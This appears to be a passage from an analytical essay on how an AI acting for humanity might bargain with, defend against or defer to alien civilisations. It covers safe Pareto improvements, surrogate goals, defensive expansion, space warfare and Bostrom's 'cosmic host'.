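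Yudkowsky has proposed a gentler policy, under which the AI sometimes accepts an unfair split, but not often enough for its neighbour to gain by demanding one. If the AI thinks half is fair and the neighbour demands 60%, the AI accepts with a probability just below 5/6. The neighbour then expects slightly less than half, assuming a refusal leaves it with nothing. If the neighbour demands 80%, the probability is just below 5/8. This policy limits the damage from honest disagreement, though a neighbour that sincerely believes 60% is fair still faces a refusal about one time in six.

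A commenter on *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* expects smart agents to solve the problem of threats by adopting policies of refusing to give in to them. DiGiovanni replies that nobody would choose to threaten an AI they already knew had such a policy, but that they may have committed to the threat earlier, when they expected a different policy. That reply seems right. Refusal deters an agent that studies the AI before deciding whether to threaten it, but an agent that has already committed to a threat will carry it out if the AI refuses.

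### Safe Pareto improvements

The remedies so far are meant to change who gives way. A safe Pareto improvement instead reduces the harm when bargaining fails, without changing who gives way. It is a change in how agents bargain that makes all of them at least as well off, however they would otherwise have bargained.

In the full Demand Game, each country leaves the decision to a commission, and each can also act without an army. If both countries send only a leader to claim the desert, no war follows and each gets 1. But neither country would disarm alone, because an armed country gets 5 against an unarmed one, which gets −5. So the two parliaments give their commissions matching public instructions, each valid only if the other parliament does the same. The commissions may choose only unarmed options, and must treat a clash between two unarmed claims as if it were war:

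| | Original armed game | Payoffs in the instructions | Real payoffs to the countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both demand** | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| **Only Aliceland demands** | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| **Only Bobbesia demands** | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| **Neither demands** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same numbers as before, so they should play as they would have played with armies. Whenever the countries would have gone to war, each now gets 1 instead of −3, and the other outcomes stay the same. If each commission demands with probability 1/4, a country's average payoff rises from 0.75 to 1. The parliaments don't need to know that probability or agree on who deserves the desert. They only need to assume that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way.

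AIs might do something similar by agreeing to honour the result of a simulated war. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study another form, called renegotiation, in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*. The agents bargain as usual, but if they end up in conflict, they switch to a less destructive outcome that both listed in advance. In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, one agent demands half the influence over a new AI's values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if refused. With renegotiation, they make the same demands and still fail to agree, but each then attempts a takeover without doomsday devices.

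The scheme may encourage risk-taking, as insurance does. If failure is less harmful, each side may demand more, and then meet a third party that never joined. DiGiovanni therefore expects agents to join only if joining doesn't lead the other side to raise its demands. To check this, each would have to know what the other would have demanded in a situation that never arose, which may be very hard with an alien.

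The agents also have to agree on which improvement to use. In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) generated 50,000 random two-player games for each of several game sizes. Letting the players pay each other made improvements much more common, but it also tended to make bargaining over which one to use harder.

Some games have no improvement of this sort even with payments. In one of Sauerberg and Oesterheld's versions of Chicken, each player loses 9 in a crash, and every other outcome gives the two players a total of 6. The players could agree to avoid real crashes, but if a crash hurt less, daring would become more attractive and they would play differently. Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose selling the savings to an outsider. When both players dare, they avoid the crash but give the outsider the 24 they saved, so each still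 loses 9. An outsider who expects each player to dare one time in six would pay 24/36, or two-thirds of a unit, for this arrangement. The players keep that payment whatever happens. To do the same, two civilisations at a border would need to find a third that could pay them.

Oesterheld has raised the more basic objection that beating the default is not a sufficient reason to adopt a plan. An agent that can make new commitments could choose a tougher stance instead of a safe Pareto improvement and hope the other side gives way. Safe Pareto improvements seem most useful to agents that already expect conflict and don't trust their own judgement about who would win.

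### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that people give an AI so that others will threaten that goal instead of anything people care about. It deals with threats that someone might actually carry out. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, Oesterheld proposed the idea in 2016 and Tobias Baumann named it in a blog post the next year.

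*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché et al., 2026) gives the example of Alice, who wants Bob to leave a local market and threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business. Bob can tell his AI agent to care as much about stopping Alice from burning $100 of her own money as about stopping the advertisements. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of success and at the same cost to herself. If the agent refuses and she carries out the threat, Bob loses nothing. An AI acting for humanity might similarly care about stopping its neighbours from wasting energy on some harmless pattern, so that a neighbour would threaten to make the pattern instead of minds that suffer.

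If the AI cares too little about the pattern, the neighbour will keep threatening what humans value, and if the AI cares too much, it will give away more than before. If the AI cares about both equally, the neighbour has no preference between the two targets, so DiGiovanni suggests making the pattern a slightly more effective target. The neighbour also has to believe that the AI cares about the pattern, which it may doubt because it can see why someone would build such a goal. An agent that enjoys cruelty for its own sake would not accept the substitute.

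Oesterheld and colleagues tested the idea with language models in 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally severe surrogate threat to burn money. Telling a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked poorly. Training it on examples worked much better, as did a procedure that detected a surrogate threat, translated it into the ordinary one, and had the model respond to the translation in a fresh context. The translation procedure also had the fewest side effects on other behaviour. The models only had to choose whether to give in, and those tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are far weaker than today's. The tests show that people can get models to respond as intended in simple cases, but not that a suspicious rival would find those responses credible.

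### Commitments that can grow

Being updateless protects an agent from threats and from being made worse off by gaining information, but the agent may choose its policy before thinking of something important. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin propose that when such an agent thinks of a new hypothesis, it should estimate the probability it ought to have given that hypothesis at the start, then follow the policy that would have been best given that probability, rather than simply react to what it has seen.

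In the Demand Game, suppose Aliceland assumes that Bobbesia predicts it and responds sensibly. Aliceland's best policy is then always to demand, which is worth 2. But Bobbesia sends an army anyway, and Aliceland realizes that Bobbesia might be "crazy", meaning that it demands whatever anyone else does. If Aliceland should have given this a probability of c from the start, always demanding was worth 2(1 − c) − 3c, or 2 − 5c. Giving way to an army was worth 0, so Aliceland should now give way if c is above 0.4. In Macé and colleagues' example, where a crash is ten times as bad as giving way, the threshold is 1/10. A closed-minded agent would ignore the new hypothesis and go to war in either case.

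The objection is that a sensible Bobbesia can exploit this by sending an army, knowing that Aliceland will then think of crazy opponents and give way. Macé and colleagues also consider an agent that ignores new hypotheses whenever changing course would let someone exploit it. That agent is safe from the trick, but it goes to war with opponents that really are crazy. Macé and colleagues prefer the agent that can sometimes be exploited, and prove that in general no agent can have both advantages.

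Much therefore depends on c, which Macé and colleagues suggest estimating partly from the evolutionary processes that shape how other agents reason. If selection tends to produce agents that never back down, an open-minded AI should give way more often. But it seems more likely that civilisations have met too rarely for selection to have this effect, in which case the AI can stand firm against most other agents.

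### Bargaining at a border

When two expanding civilisations meet, their nearest colonies may be only a few light years apart and able to exchange messages within years, but their home worlds may be much farther away. If a home world is 100 million light years from the border, a colony that sends it a question will wait 200 million years for the answer. The colonies will therefore have to decide for themselves, using policies they brought with them. Since both sides wrote those policies before they knew anything about each other, they may already have run a commitment race without noticing. An AI could reduce this risk by sending out colonies that can revise their demands.

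Each side can count ships, watch a demilitarised zone and inspect machines near the border, but it sees the other's interior only as it was millions of years ago. A neighbour could hand over its bargaining software for study, but it couldn't prove that its distant colonies run the same program. Agreements about where the border runs are therefore easier to trust than promises about how each side treats the minds deep inside its territory. The two sides can also trade in small steps. If they swap a thousand star systems one at a time, neither ever risks more than one, and even at ten years per swap they finish in 10,000 years.

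Suppose two sides can either divide a cluster worth 1 or fight over it. Each has an even chance of winning a war, which would destroy a fifth of the cluster. Fighting is then worth 0.4 to each side, so both prefer any division that gives each between 40% and 60%. They can still fail to agree if both have locked in a demand for 60%, or if they are too optimistic about winning. If each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each values war at 0.56, and no division can give both that much. The two sides could correct such mistakes by letting each other inspect their forces, though this may also reveal weaknesses.

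What a neighbour would accept in place of fighting depends on what it wants:

| Neighbour's aim | What might buy peace | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| A few particular places or projects | Those places or projects | The AI may want the same places |
| Room for its own people | A share of the space | Agreeing on the share |
| Art, welfare or less suffering everywhere | Space, or changes inside the AI's territory | Checking that the AI made the changes |
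| Only growth | More space | Each payment makes the neighbour stronger |

Neighbours that care about many things are the easiest to satisfy. One that hates suffering might give up a whole cluster if the AI promised to prevent suffering throughout its own territory, which the AI probably wanted to do anyway. A pure expander accepts only more space. It will still avoid a war in which it would lose more territory than it gained, so in the example above it would take half the cluster rather than fight for an even chance at what was left after the war. It might also trade distant galaxies for a smaller number that it could reach sooner, which would suit a patient AI.

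Such a deal needs someone with the authority to make it on behalf of all the expanders. If they resemble the colonists in Hanson's model, each colony acts on its own, and a treaty with one would not restrain the next. Making concessions to every colony that arrives would attract more of them, so only defences could hold the border.

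## Expanding first to keep space from others

Defensive expansion means taking space to stop others from taking it, or to be safe from them. An AI that reached more galaxies before its rivals would push its borders with them farther out, and some rivals might find nothing left to settle. An AI might do this even if it didn't want to use the space. If it thought an approaching civilisation would fill a galaxy with suffering, it could have reason to get there first, even if it then left the galaxy empty.

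The case for making this a general policy rests on five claims:

1. Others would take the space if the AI did not.
2. Whoever holds a region first can keep it.
3. The others would put the space to worse use than the AI would.
4. Expanding quickly does not ruin what the AI is trying to protect.
5. The policy still works if other civilisations reason the same way.

### Whether anyone else is coming

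The best-known reason to expect other civilisations is that ours seems to have appeared surprisingly early. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) assumes that advanced life needs several "hard steps", such as the origin of life, each of which would normally take far longer than a planet stays habitable. With n such steps, the chance that a planet completes them all within time T is proportional to Tⁿ. If there are six, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long as Earth is a million times as likely to produce advanced life. About 95% of stars outlast the Sun, some by a factor of 2,000. Unless nearly all the small, long-lived stars are unsuitable for life, most civilisations should appear long after ours.

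"If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare" explains humanity's early appearance by the spread of "grabby" civilisations, which expand at a steady speed, visibly change the space they hold, and last until another grabby civilisation displaces them. Once they have filled the universe, no new civilisation can arise in empty space, so anyone who sees an empty universe, as humans do, must be early.

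The model has three parameters:

- The power n sets how steeply the birth rate of grabby civilisations rises with time. Life appeared about 0.4 billion years after Earth became habitable, and complex life has about 1.1 billion years left. If e hard steps divide Earth's 5.4 billion habitable years into e + 1 roughly equal waits, the early wait suggests that e is about 12.5 and the late one suggests 3.9. After some corrections, Hanson and colleagues use 6 as a middle value for n and 3 to 12 as a plausible range.
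- A time constant sets how common these births are. Hanson and colleagues estimate it by assuming that today is a typical date for a grabby civilisation to begin.
- The speed of expansion comes from the empty sky. Slow expanders would show up as patches far larger than the full moon, whereas the light from fast ones arrives only shortly before they do. Since nobody has seen such patches, the speed is probably more than half that of light.

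On these estimates, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and our descendants would meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. Each civilisation would end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even the top of that range is less than 0.2% of the 20 billion galaxies that Ord thinks we could reach if nobody else were there.

The model shows that a crowded universe could look empty from here, but it is weaker evidence that the universe is crowded. If only stars like the Sun can host advanced life, humans are not especially early, and the model has less to explain. The simplest explanation for an empty sky is still that life is very rare.

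The sky might also look empty because expansion is hard to see. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) argues that machine civilisations could spread without harvesting energy on a scale visible across galaxies, so an empty-looking sky rules out only conspicuous ones. The philosopher Magnus Vinding has raised the similar possibility of "quiet expansionist" civilisations. Hanson and colleagues also say that if alien regions look only subtly different, the estimate of speed fails, and astronomers should search for faint circular borders in the sky.

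Expanding first would be riskier if some agents expand without visible signs, because an AI that sent probes to claim an apparently empty galaxy could be invading one that already had an owner.

The most relevant estimate for this policy comes from Finnveden's *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (2019). It uses the self-indication assumption, which favours theories with more observers like us. Suppose civilisations arise once per 10¹⁰, 10²⁰ or 10³⁰ stars, and the observable universe has 10²² stars. The first density would give a trillion civilisations, and at least one would almost certainly have reached us by now. Of the other two, self-indication favours the denser by ten billion to one, because it contains that many more civilisations like ours. The result is the highest density that fits comfortably with our seeing no other civilisations, around 100 in the observable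 universe. Finnveden argues that several non-causal decision theories recommend the same actions, at least to people who care about total value, because these people's choices matter more if there are more copies of them.

Finnveden then simulated civilisations arising at random and spreading at 80% of the speed of light. On average, probes from Earth were the first to arrive in 5% of the space they could reach. Without Earth's probes, others would eventually have taken 64% of that space, and the rest would have stayed empty. Under different assumptions, the share others would have taken ranged from roughly 50% to 80%.

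If we did not expand, about a third of the space we could reach first would belong to nobody. Finnveden later lowered this estimate to about a tenth for the case of human extinction, since another intelligent species might evolve on Earth and expand instead. The lower estimate does not apply to an AI that survives and chooses not to expand, provided it can stop others on Earth from leaving.

*Other civilizations would recover 84% of our cosmic resources* bases its best guess of 84% on simulations in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, and treats Finnveden's 64% as a cautious alternative. But it finds that the claim mostly fails for someone who follows causal decision theory and ignores their own distant copies. Such a person has little reason to favour worlds with many civilisations, and may well be alone. The chance that somebody else would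 take a galaxy therefore ranges from very low to more than 80%, depending more on decision theory and anthropics than on astronomy.

### Lasers, projectiles and invasion fleets

Claiming a region is pointless if a later arrival can easily take it. In *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant*, Millidge (2025) imagines a war between two evenly matched civilisations, one filling the Milky Way and the other Andromeda, 2.5 million light years away. Each has reached the limits of technology and can use all the energy of its galaxy.

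The attacker could aim lasers powered by its stars at one target, delivering about 10³⁵ watts. Blowing Earth apart takes about 10³² joules, so the beam would need about a millisecond. (Millidge gives 10 microseconds, and Wiblin's retelling of the analysis, *War in space*, gives "a few microseconds".) The target would have no warning, because nothing can travel ahead of the light.

Focusing such a beam is much harder than Millidge supposes. Light spreads as it travels, so an array of width D makes a spot about λL/D wide, where λ is the wavelength and L the distance. At a wavelength of one micrometre, making a spot the size of Earth from 2.5 million light years away takes an array nearly 2 million kilometres across. A spot 300 kilometres wide, closer to what Millidge has in mind, takes an array about 80 million kilometres across, or half the distance from Earth to the Sun. Millidge mentions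 arrays thousands of kilometres across. An anonymous physics review, *Is space warfare really defense-dominant?*, points out this mistake but overestimates the required width by a factor of about a thousand.

Even a badly focused beam would destroy a planet. An array 1,000 kilometres wide would make a spot 24 million kilometres across. If many such arrays put 10³⁵ watts into that spot, Earth would absorb enough energy to blow it apart in about an hour. The review also objects that lasers across a galaxy could not synchronise during a battle, because signals between them would take too long. This delay would prevent quick changes of target, but the attacker could still schedule a strike a hundred thousand years in advance.

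The laser fails against targets that move, because the attacker's information is old. When a beam from Andromeda arrives, the picture used to aim it is 5 million years out of date. If a habitat had changed its speed by 100 metres per second just after that picture, then, ignoring gravity, it could be anywhere within 1.7 light years of where the attacker expected it. Spreading the galaxy's entire output over that area would give each square metre about 130 watts, a tenth of the sunlight that reaches Earth, which would warm the habitat only slightly.

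Millidge's defender therefore lives in billions of mobile habitats and treats anything near a star as expendable. The review replies that scattered habitats can't hide, because they give off as much waste heat as crowded ones. But their unpredictable movement protects them from lasers, since an attacker who sees a habitat as it was 2.5 million years ago still doesn't know where to shoot. The review has a stronger objection to Millidge's suggestion of sheltering behind a black hole. Gravity bends passing light towards the region behind the hole, which could make the beam there brighter.

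A projectile moving at nearly the speed of light can steer towards a moving habitat as it approaches. It can also home in on waste heat, so the review's point about heat matters here. But at 90% of light speed, it takes 2.78 million years to cross about 2.5 million light-years, which gives a defender who sees the launch about 280,000 years to prepare. The defender then needs only to blind the projectile, disable its engines and push it slightly off course.

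By the review's calculation, this push would take a lot of energy, about 10²⁰ joules to move a billion-kilogram projectile 100 kilometres sideways in the last light hour of its flight. But the attacker would have to give that projectile about 10²⁶ joules, so even on the review's figures the defender would use about a millionth as much energy. Very small projectiles seem more dangerous. A one-gram pellet at this speed carries as much energy as 28 kilotons of TNT, and a defender might have to find and stop enormous numbers of them. Neither Millidge nor the review gives an estimate of the resources this would take.

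Invasion fleets are the least promising weapon because they have to slow down. A rocket has to carry its braking fuel the whole way. A ship could instead brake with a magnetic sail that drags against the thin gas between galaxies, as the review points out, but the sail would glow. Either way, the fleet would be visible, perhaps for thousands of years, and would then face a defender with the industry of a whole galaxy nearby.

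Attackers thus seem to lose more than they gain, and the review accepts this conclusion but rejects several steps in the argument for it. The main weakness is the assumption that the two sides are equal. A civilisation that has just reached a galaxy does not yet have billions of habitats or galaxy-wide sensors, and Millidge thinks a first strike could destroy it with few resources. Inside a single galaxy, where the attacker's information is much more recent, the defender's advantage is small. Some weapons might also make it irrelevant who holds a region. Hanson and colleagues mention a civilisation that triggers a collapse of the vacuum, which would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path.

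In *Colder Wars*, Gwern argues that deterrence will fail in space and that pre-emptive strikes are nearly certain. His argument is most plausible for civilisations that, like ours, live on one or a few planets with predictable orbits. Earth's survival is some evidence against there being civilisations nearby that strike pre-emptively. Millidge notes that Earth's forests and reefs would have been visible to any galaxy-wide civilisation for hundreds of millions of years, and nobody has destroyed them.

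If defence does dominate, the first holder keeps its territory, so the early rush of settlement decides ownership almost permanently. Millidge takes this as a reason to expand early, but it also removes one of the two motives for defensive expansion. An AI that can hold its own galaxies against a neighbour with a thousand times as many doesn't need a buffer for safety. The remaining motive is to stop others from using the space.

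### What denying space is worth

Finnveden gives a simple way to value this. Count the AI's use of a region as 1. Let q be the chance that others would otherwise take the region, and a the worth of their use compared with the AI's. Claiming the region gains the AI's use and gives up what others would have done there, so it is worth

1 − qa.

If the AI claims the region and leaves it unused, the 1 disappears and the claim is worth −qa. With q at 2/3, roughly Finnveden's estimate, the results are:

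| Worth of others' use (a) | Claim and use | Claim and leave unused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | −0.33 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| −1 | 1.67 | 0.67 |

If a is 0.5, the others' use of the region is half as good as the AI's, so claiming it is worth less than it would be in an empty universe, where no one else would have put it to good use. Keeping others out counts in favour of expansion only when a is negative, meaning that what they would do is worse than leaving the region empty. Many arguments for defensive expansion show only that strangers would use the space less well than we would, which is a reason to expand for the sake of using the space but not for the sake of keeping others out.

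The formula also shows that speed matters for a region that a rival is about to take, where arriving first is worth 1 − a. If the rival's use of the region is 90% as good as the AI's, a is 0.9 and arriving first is worth only 0.1, so the AI should not use many resources or risk a war to do it. If the rival's use is as bad as the AI's is good, a is −1 and arriving first is worth 2. A region that nobody else wants will still be there later, since Ord calculated that waiting a year loses only one part in 5 billion of what we could reach.

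Any figure for *a* is mostly a guess. *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* hypothesises that humanity's civilisation would produce about as much value as others, which would put *a* close to 1. Wiblin thinks that whether humans are better than the civilisation that would replace them depends on such things as our wisdom and our ability to avoid tyranny. Finnveden expects humans to be more likely than aliens to share a human's values, though there may be some convergence. He later guessed that we would care about a random civilisation's values 18% as much as our own. If we use that figure for *a*, the value of a claim is 0.88, and it falls to 0.70 if evidential cooperation raises the weight to 45%.

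The average value of a can be positive even if a few rivals would be disastrous. Suppose a is 0.6 for nine in ten possible rivals, and the other one in ten would create enough suffering to make a −3. The average is 0.24, so keeping out a typical rival is a loss, but most of the danger comes from the one in ten. An AI that could tell them apart would stand aside for most rivals and race only the dangerous ones. Usually it can't, because light from a fast-expanding neighbour arrives too late to reveal much about that neighbour.

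Pure expanders are the rivals people most want to exclude, but even for them, a is not obviously negative. To spread between galaxies they would need advanced technology and probably great intelligence. If any mind that models itself and the world is conscious, they might have rich inner lives, and continual competition might keep their world varied. They could just as well have no experience at all, or live in constant conflict and pain. Since a could be positive, negative or zero, the case for keeping them out has to rest largely on the risk of suffering.

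Some people expect even humanity's expansion to do more harm than good. On their view, if q is 2/3, claiming a region reduces harm overall only if the others' use of it would be more than 1.5 times as bad as ours.

### How expansion can spoil what it protects

All these figures hold only if the settlers use the region as the AI intended. They could fall short by using up resources in the race, locking in their values too early, or becoming pure expanders on the way.

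Expansion probably needs only a modest amount of fuel, since Sandberg estimates that even very fast settlement uses a tiny share of the resources it reaches. Defence may require greater sacrifices. In Millidge's account, a defender that wants to be safe has to give up dense clusters of computing, which are the best places for large, fast minds, and can't build anything important near a star or a galaxy's central black hole. A civilisation that expands for the sake of art or happiness would have to produce them in ways compatible with permanent defence.

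Expansion also creates borders. Finnveden estimates that 1.7% of the space we could reach would eventually be reached by exactly one other civilisation. That is over a third as much as the space we would reach first. If meetings tend to go badly, claiming such space could create conflicts that would not otherwise have happened.

Small losses can together remove more than half of a claim's value. Suppose a is 0.5 and a claim is worth 0.67. If racing and defending use up a tenth of the region's value, and the settlers have a 30% chance of becoming pure expanders whose use of the region is worth nothing, the region yields 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. After subtracting the 0.33 that others would have produced, the claim is worth 0.30. If the chance of becoming pure expanders is 63%, the claim is worth nothing.

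When the rivals really are bad, the worst outcome is that the AI's own settlers become like them. Suppose a is −0.5 for both. In two-thirds of the regions, it makes no difference who arrives, since both do the same harm. The other third would have stayed empty, so the settlers' harm there is additional. The average loss is 0.17 per region. An AI that expands to keep space from pure expanders therefore needs to be more confident in its settlers than in its guess about the aliens.

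Better preparation could reduce these risks, and as far as aliens are concerned, there is plenty of time for it. Suppose the AI would first meet aliens in 500 million years, and both sides expand at the same speed. If the AI waits a million years before expanding, the border where they meet shifts towards it by half the distance the AI would have expanded in that time, and the AI loses about 0.3% of its volume. Even in the earliest 1% of cases in one of Hanson and colleagues' scenarios, where the meeting comes after 19 million years, the loss is about 8%. These are upper estimates, because the borders in other directions are farther away.

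The serious pressure to expand quickly comes from rivals on Earth, because a faction that leaves a little earlier than the others can take everything. Fear of aliens is therefore a poor reason to lock in humanity's values this century.

### If everyone reasons this way

Suppose two civilisations can reach the same empty cluster, worth 1 to whoever uses it. If both hold back or both race, they split it evenly. If only one races, it gets 80%. A racer burns a fifth of what it takes, and each values the other's use at 0.2 of its own. The AI's payoffs are:

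| | Other holds back | Other races |
|---|---|---|
| **AI holds back** | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| **AI races** | 0.68 | 0.48 |

This is another prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side does, the AI gets more by racing, but if both race, each gets 0.48 instead of the 0.60 they would get if both held back. Under CDT, the AI should race. Under EDT, it should hold back if the other side is more than about 75% likely to make the same choice.

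The less each side values the other's use of space, the more tempting it is to race. If each values the other's use at 0.5, holding back against a patient neighbour gives 0.75 and racing gives 0.74, so neither side gains by racing alone. But if the AI expects the other side to race, it does better to race too, because racing then gives 0.60 and holding back gives 0.52. Two civilisations that value each other's use this much could therefore still race out of fear, even though neither wants more than half.

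Finnveden makes a similar argument about struggles for influence. A supporter of faction A can fight faction B or work on something both factions want, and a distant supporter of B probably faces the same choice. If A's supporter works on the shared goal, A loses a little influence locally, but the choice is evidence that B's supporter is also giving up some influence elsewhere. So evidential cooperation is a reason to put less into contests that one side can win only at the other's expense. But if agents correlate mostly with those who share their values, as DiGiovanni argues, an AI that holds back should mainly expect its distant allies to hold back too and lose space.

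A pure expander will race whatever others do, so correlated decisions are no reason for the AI to hold back against it. But the AI may not be able to tell a pure expander from a neighbour that expands out of fear, because both would send out probes as fast as they could. If the AI treats every fast-expanding neighbour as a threat and races too, others will have the same reason to fear it.

Townsend (2020), in *Strategic Choice and the Orbital Security Dilemma*, describes a similar problem among states today. Many people believe that attackers have the advantage in Earth orbit, and Townsend argues that this mistaken belief leads states to dismiss ways of reassuring each other and to arm instead. Orbits around one planet are a poor model for galaxies, where defence is probably easier, but two civilisations could still race because each wrongly thinks it can't hold its own territory.

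### Other ways to keep pure expanders out

An AI might claim space and leave it unused, at least until humanity has decided how to use it. This avoids committing to a plan too early, and the AI could later give regions to civilisations that prove decent. If it neither used the space nor gave it away, the claim would be worth only −qa, which is positive if the others are harmful and negative otherwise.

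Defending an empty galaxy may also be harder than defending a settled one. Millidge's defender wins with sensors and lasers spread throughout a busy galaxy, and a few sentries would have far fewer of them. The AI would therefore have to build much of that machinery even to keep the galaxy empty, and an approaching neighbour might not believe that an AI with so many weapons was only trying to preserve it. The stars would also keep burning their fuel, although a civilisation able to take stars apart could save some of it.

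A more generous policy would leave room for young civilisations. Grabby civilisations, as Hanson and colleagues define them, prevent others like us from appearing in the space they hold, so early expansion also keeps space from civilisations that do not exist yet. These can't race, bargain or retaliate, so only the AI's values or a wider norm would protect them.

Protecting quiet civilisations might require an AI to give up very little territory. Hanson and colleagues put the origins of grabby civilisations at roughly one per million galaxies. If a thousand civilisations stay quiet for every one that expands, about one galaxy in a thousand would contain a civilisation, and an AI that left each of them an entire galaxy would give up around 0.1% of its territory. Planets with simple life could be far more common, and the AI could set aside a single star system for each.

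An AI that protects a young civilisation faces a hard choice when that civilisation matures and wants to expand, or begins to torture its own members. If the AI surrounded the civilisation, it could step in at any time. That is safer for the neighbours, but it leaves the civilisation free only as long as the AI permits. The AI might prefer to offer the civilisation a known share of space in return for limits on how it treats others.

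The most direct way to keep space from pure expanders is to avoid creating any. Humanity can't stop aliens from creating them, but it could forbid anyone on Earth to build agents that want growth for its own sake, and limit how fast any group may reproduce, arm or send out probes. Ordinary rivals would often welcome such limits because a race wastes resources they all want, but a pure expander would not, so the limits have to be in place before one is powerful enough to resist. They would also have to cover agents that only partly value growth, since agents that come to want power for its own sake may gain an advantage over those that want it for something else.

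Control strong enough to do this is dangerous in itself. A government or AI that decides which values may exist could become a tyranny, and even one that tried to protect good values could lock in its people's mistakes and stop them from learning. The control would also have to last, because a single group of settlers beyond its reach could restart the competition. The choice between control and competition therefore depends partly on how bad a world of pure expanders would be.

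Small differences in speed rarely matter much between civilisations with separate origins. If defence is also strong, a civilisation that restrains itself at home keeps nearly all the territory it reaches. This answers the fear some people have that it would lose to aliens that did not restrain themselves. Restraint would be much more damaging if attackers had the advantage, because pure expanders would put everything into weapons and others would have to keep up. Before the first settlers leave, an AI has to decide how much competition to allow at home, so it should want to learn whether defence dominates before it makes that decision.

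## Deferring to norms that other civilisations may share

An AI acting on humanity's behalf could decide for itself when to claim a galaxy, refuse a demand or help a stranger. Or it could consider whether the most powerful agents in the universe already share norms about these things and, if they do, follow them. Immigrants do something similar when they obey a new country's laws before forming a view on each one.

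### Bostrom's cosmic host

The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes the fullest case for deference in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (2024). He defines the "cosmic host" as the entity or entities "whose preferences and concordats dominate at the largest scale", which includes any other universes. The host might consist of galactic civilisations, superintelligences, beings who run our world as a simulation, or a god.

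Bostrom thinks a host probably exists because it could exist in several ways. An infinite universe, or a vast collection of universes, would contain advanced civilisations somewhere. If we live in a simulation, somebody is running it. Some religion may be right about a powerful deity, and humanity may one day build superintelligences that join the host or become one. But these possibilities involve very different hosts. A simulator could end our world tomorrow, whereas a civilisation in an unreachable galaxy can't affect it, and evidence that space is infinite supports only the existence of the second kind.

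Even an unreachable host might influence us indirectly, through the mutual prediction that acausal trade requires. An earlier draft, Bostrom's *Base Camp for Mt. Ethics* (2022), compares us to a worker whom only a junior manager can reward or punish. The worker still has reason to learn what the senior manager wants, because that partly determines how the junior manager reacts.

Besides this prudential reason, Bostrom gives moral ones. The host's norms might be part of morality itself. In the 2022 draft, moral truths depend on what a community praises and condemns, after correcting for simple errors, and communities belong to larger ones, up to the whole cosmos. We might also owe the host ordinary consideration, just as a passenger strong enough to close the window in a sleeping compartment should leave it open if everyone else wants it open. And if moral truth doesn't depend on what anyone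 wants, the host is probably better at finding it than we are, since it surpasses us at nearly everything else.

Bostrom concludes that any superintelligence we build should become a "good cosmic citizen", one that respects the host's norms, cooperates widely and keeps for its own purposes only what those norms allow. He also recommends approaching the question with humility, and suggests that a hard maximising attitude might itself be wrong.

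Bostrom also thinks the host may want us to build superintelligence, which could discover the host's norms and apply them far better than humans can. A superintelligence fully aligned with the host would even shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. Bostrom expects the host to accept delays for solving alignment but to dislike those that make it much more likely that we never build superintelligence. A leading developer that stops for six months to check its safety measures will probably start again before its competitors catch up, but a six-month worldwide ban might become permanent.

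This conclusion depends on what the host wants. A civilisation that hoped to settle our region might prefer that humanity never built anything able to compete for it, unless the new AI would hand the region over.

### Norms that anyone could work out

The AI researcher Andrew Critch expects distant civilisations to share norms much closer to everyday human morality. In *Acausal normalcy* (2023), he argues that they have little reason to simulate one another and make exotic private deals. It is easier to work out which rules nearly everyone would accept, and a civilisation that follows such rules can gain from many others at once.

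Such reasoning could fall into the same loop as acausal trade. Critch's way out uses a result in logic called Payor's lemma. Let x mean "everyone in the group follows the rule", and let □x mean "x is provable". Suppose it is provable that everyone will follow the rule if they can prove □x → x, which means that if x is provable, it is true. In symbols, this policy is □(□x → x) → x. Then:

1. If x is true, □x → x is true as well.
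2. Step 1 is provable, so if x is provable, □x → x is provable too. In symbols, □x → □(□x → x).
3. By the policy, □(□x → x) gives x. Combined with step 2, this proves □x → x.
4. Since step 3 is a proof, □(□x → x) holds.
5. By the policy again, x holds, and everyone follows the rule.

The reasoning ends after a few lines, without any civilisation simulating another. But each member has to be able to prove what the others' policy is, which would be hard for civilisations that have never met. The proof would also work equally well for "ask before entering" and "give everything to the largest expander", so the content of the rules has to come from somewhere else.

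Critch suggests that the norms civilisations may share come from boundaries. Cells have membranes, people have skins and countries have borders, and each depends on others not crossing its boundary at will. Rules about asking for consent are therefore likely to be common, and aliens who follow them would ask before visiting Earth. Critch also expects no norm against a species continuing to exist, because most species that exist want to. He doesn't expect AIs to discover and obey such norms automatically.

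In a comment on the essay, Wei Dai doubted that distant civilisations would settle on norms, since they might merge their goals into one. He added that most of the agents involved might be misaligned AIs, which makes it harder to say what they would agree on. Critch replied that a merger also needs rules, such as which formula to use and what to do about an agent that exaggerates its preferences to get more. This answers the first doubt well but hardly addresses the second. Another commenter expected that the agents with the most to offer would be aggressive expanders, since others would have dropped out or lost.

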